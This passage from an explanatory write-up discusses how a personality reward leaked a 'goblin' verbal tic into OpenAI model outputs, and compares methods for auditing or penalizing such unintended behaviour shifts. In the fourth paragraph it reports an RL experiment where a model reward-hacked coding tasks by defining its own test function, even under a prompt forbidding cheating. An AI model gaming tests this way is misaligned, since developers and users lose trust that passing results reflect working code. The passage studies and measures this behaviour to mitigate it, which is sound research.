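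OpenAI could also have ranked all words by the reward gap in its existing training outputs, without choosing any in advance. The concept-level audit of preference data by Bhalla and colleagues does something similar with features of a model's activations, so it can find habits that aren't tied to a single word. Open-ended audits, such as those with Petri, don't need a list of words either. Testers and users, who noticed this habit first, also didn't need one.

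All of these methods still need a person to judge the results. A ranking of words under the Nerdy reward would have put "goblin" among many other whimsical words, which the reward was meant to encourage. The word would have looked more suspicious in a comparison of responses without the personality prompt, where nobody had asked for it. Once OpenAI's investigation had a starting point, it also found tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

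*The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on the case, argues that OpenAI caught this habit only because it involved one searchable noun. A shift in how confident a model sounds or how often it uses a tool would be much harder to spot. The commentary adds that such leaks are probably far more common than people notice. That may be right, but one incident can't show how common they are. OpenAI's own account also leaves at least one point unresolved. It begins with complaints about overfamiliarity and, as andreea notes, never returns to them.

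A developer can also try to limit unwanted changes without finding them first. Zhao and colleagues train the model under one prompt and add a penalty when its responses under the default prompt move away from those of the starting model. They tested this with RL on programming problems where the model could cheat by defining its own test function. After ordinary training under a programmer prompt, the model cheated in 49.8% of responses with that prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under all four prompts they tried. Accuracy under the training prompt was 38.0% before training, 45.4% after training without the penalty, and 44.2% after training with it. A standard KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the cheating but kept less of the accuracy gain.

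The penalty isn't defined in terms of cheating, so in principle it could reduce goblin mentions too. In the fine-tuning experiments, a similar penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen and kept the habit under the training prompt. In the RL experiment, though, the penalty also removed the rewarded behaviour under the training prompt, which would be a drawback for a personality that is supposed to be playful. The penalty also requires a condition in which the model's behaviour should stay the same. There is no such condition if the reward applies to ordinary conversations, as the thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o presumably did.
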